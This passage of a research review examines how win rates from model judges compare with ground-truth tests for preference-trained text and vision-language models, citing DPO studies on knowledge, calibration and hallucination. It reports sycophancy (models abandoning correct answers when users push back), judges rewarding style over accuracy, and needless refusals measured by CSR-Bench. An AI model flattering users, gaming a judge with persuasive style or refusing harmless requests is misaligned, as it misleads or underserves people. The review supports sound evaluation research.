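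Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared a model judge's preferences with tests that have known answers. They combined 19 such tests, with 152,380 items in total, into scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The judged score was the win rate against an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions. All the models were text-only versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each arrow runs from the SFT model to the same model after DPO:

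| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO raised the judged win rate and lowered world knowledge every time. The Magpie model after DPO had by far the highest win rate, 40.8%, but the Tulu model before DPO, with a win rate of only 4.3%, beat it on all three other measures.

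The safety results are weaker evidence against using win rates to measure alignment. Safety scores rose slightly after DPO on two of the datasets, and the largest rise in win rate came with the largest rise in safety. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Feuer and colleagues suggest calling one model better aligned than another only if it is better on all three tested measures. None of the three DPO models meets that standard, because each lost some knowledge.

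In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the Magpie model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The judge may have missed many of the factual changes, since each affected only one claim, whereas sarcasm is obvious throughout. Either way, the score was a poor way to detect false statements. Feuer and colleagues caution that they used a single judge benchmark, so others may behave differently.

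### Preference and truth with images

Evidence from VLMs is more mixed. In an evaluation of *RubiCap* (2026), a method for training captioning models, expert annotators compared pairs of anonymous captions for each image and preferred RubiCap's to those of larger models. One of these rivals, with 32 billion parameters, covered more details than another with 72 billion but also hallucinated more. The annotators seem to have favored the more accurate captions. However, they also found the 32-billion-parameter model's nested bullet points hard to read, so its style may have counted against it as much as its errors.

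Models that differ in accuracy can also have the same win rate. In *RoVRM* (2024), GPT-4V, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all have a win rate of 100% on one set of image instructions. But on AMBER, a test that uses images with annotated objects, their hallucination rates are 30.7% for GPT-4V, 24.9% for GPT-4o and 18.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The win rate had probably reached its ceiling, so users can't tell from it which of the three models to trust.

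One remedy is to ask judges about truth and helpfulness separately. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers distinguish answers that were merely less helpful from answers that contradicted the image. But it then trained a single reward model on both, so a more useful tone can still make up for an invented object in the score. For evaluation, it is better to keep the two judgements separate.

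### Sycophancy under pressure

Sycophancy is a useful test of the third premise because it may appear only when a user pushes back. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* gave text-only models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers with 11 different messages, such as a demand to admit the mistake. When challenged, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 changed 12% of its right answers to wrong ones after SFT and 32% after DPO. The paper used only questions that every model answered correctly at first, so a test without the challenges would have found no difference in accuracy.

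The increase came largely from how OLMo's developers built the preference pairs. In about half of them, a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. DPO seems to have transferred this difference to the trained model, although the answers contained no obvious sycophancy. Training on these pairs with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

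Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three text-only models at each stage of training. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

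They also tested OLMo 3. When users disputed its answers to mathematical and medical questions, the share of correct answers it gave up rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% after DPO. The starting rate was much higher than in the other paper and the increase much smaller, so the results depend heavily on the choice of questions and challenges. In both papers, the official Tülu 3 model became less sycophantic under challenge after DPO. Developers therefore have to test each model under challenge rather than rely on its win rate on single-turn prompts.

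### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath take almost the opposite view, that everything in preference learning should be understood through win rate. They argue partly that the alternatives are worse. DPO's loss, for example, can fall while the model's own answers get worse, so a win rate on newly generated answers is a better guide for choosing a checkpoint.

They also derive how much SFT on preferred answers can achieve. Let $q(y)$ be the average probability that the judge prefers answer $y$ to another answer from the original model. If training fits the preferred answers exactly, the win rate over the original model is

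$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{Var}_y\,[\,q(y)\,]$$

The gain depends on how much $q$ varies across the model's answers. Suppose a VLM answers "four" half the time and "six" half the time, and the judge always prefers "four". If identical answers count as ties, $q$ is 0.75 for "four" and 0.25 for "six". The variance of $q$ is 0.0625, so the win rate after SFT is 62.5%. The model now answers "four" 75% of the time.

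Now suppose the judge always prefers "six", perhaps because the model writes its wrong answers in a livelier style. The formula again gives a win rate of 62.5%, but the model's accuracy has fallen from 50% to 25%. The theorem still holds, because it describes the win rate with a particular judge, whether or not that judge is right about the image.

Zhang and Ranganath explicitly limit their claim to evaluation "based on preference data alone". They experimented on text-only models with 2.8 billion parameters and used the same judge model to label the training pairs and compute the win rates. This is a sensible way to study optimisation, but it provides no independent standard for checking whether the judge is right.

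For questions about images, there is other evidence, such as object labels, answer keys and the image itself. An evaluator who has it no longer meets the condition of the proof. Two further features of the argument also fit image-grounded truth poorly:

- Each prompt counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A dangerous misreading on 1% of medical images can therefore change the win rate by at most one point.
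- If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the same model is best against every opponent. Real preferences can be circular. *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* (2024) found that about 14% of human annotations and 11% of GPT-4V's preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

A win rate supports a stronger claim if the judges apply a stated standard. The experts who worked with Sencar and colleagues first wrote principles for a good answer, including factual accuracy and a fair account of scholarly disagreement. Their win rate is evidence that a model's answers agree with those principles, not that Muslims in general would prefer them. For prompts with images, *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) used a win rate that scores helpfulness and harmlessness together, so needless refusals count against a model. It also measured how often harmful requests succeeded, which a good average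 on other prompts could hide.

### Four combinations of results

ECE and win rate can improve or worsen in any combination, and each combination has at least two plausible causes:

| | Higher win rate | Lower win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower ECE** | The model reads images better, or it writes longer captions and its probabilities have become flatter | The model has learned to express doubt, or it has lost knowledge and confidence together |
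| **Higher ECE** | Better answers with inflated confidence, or more persuasive wrong answers | Overfitting to the preference pairs, or more refusals of harmful requests |

If calibration and win rate both improve, a hallucination test on the same captions can help separate the causes. A model that reads images better should mention fewer absent objects without leaving out more of those present. Omissions matter because a model can hallucinate less by writing less. In the AMBER results in *RoVRM*, GPT-4o-mini had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4V (18.5% versus 30.7%) but also covered a smaller share of the objects (58.4% versus 67.1%). *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) produced a similar trade-off within one model by changing a single setting while the model was writing.

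The size of the test also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used MMHal-Bench, which has 96 images, and AMBER's captioning test, which has 1,004. At a hallucination rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 9 points on MMHal-Bench and about 3 points on AMBER's test.

Hallucination tests can be wrong too. CHAIR, a common measure, flags objects that a caption mentions but the image's annotations lack. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) checked flagged captions by hand and found that over 55% of the supposed hallucinations were unjustified. Some captions had correctly said that an object was absent. The problem was worse for detailed captions, so it can reverse a comparison when one model writes in more detail than the other. If CHAIR flags 30% of a new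 model's captions and 25% of the old one's, but 60% and 40% of those flags are wrong, the true rates are 12% and 15%. It helps to check a sample of each model's flags by hand.

When ECE improves but the win rate falls, the evaluator should test which questions the model declines to answer. Suppose a test has 100 answerable questions and 100 questions about objects hidden from view. A model that has learned to express doubt might decline 80 of the questions about hidden objects and only 5 of the answerable ones. A model that has lost knowledge might decline 50 of the questions about hidden objects and 45 of the answerable ones, or make more mistakes on the answerable ones. In the first case, the lower win rate may come from a judge who prefers definite answers.

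Evidence from text-only models suggests that DPO will raise a model's win rate and worsen its ECE. If the answers have improved and only the confidence is too high, accuracy should be higher and temperature scaling should correct much of the calibration error. If the model has instead become more persuasive, accuracy will be flat and people will accept more of its wrong answers. To measure this, an evaluator can use Wen and colleagues' design with images, having annotators judge single answers under a time limit and comparing their verdicts with an answer key. A second group without a time limit would show whether closer inspection removes the effect.

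If both numbers get worse, overfitting is a likely cause. According to *DA-DPO*, DPO for multimodal models is prone to overfitting, particularly when the preference data are imbalanced. If that is the cause, earlier checkpoints should do better on new images. But both numbers can also get worse because the new model is safer. Suppose 10% of the prompts ask for something harmful, the new model refuses them all, and the judge prefers the old model's compliance. If the two models are otherwise equal, the new one's win rate is 45%. If the evaluator also counts each refusal as a wrong answer given with 0.95 confidence, the refusals can add almost 0.10 to the ECE.

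A safety test can distinguish overfitting from appropriate refusal if it mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. *CSR-Bench* (2026) tests VLMs on both. Qwen3-VL-8B ranked first on safety but worst on needless refusals, while Ovis2.5-9B ranked best among open models on needless refusals but worst on safety. A model that has learned which requests are harmful should improve on the harmful prompts without refusing more of the harmless ones.
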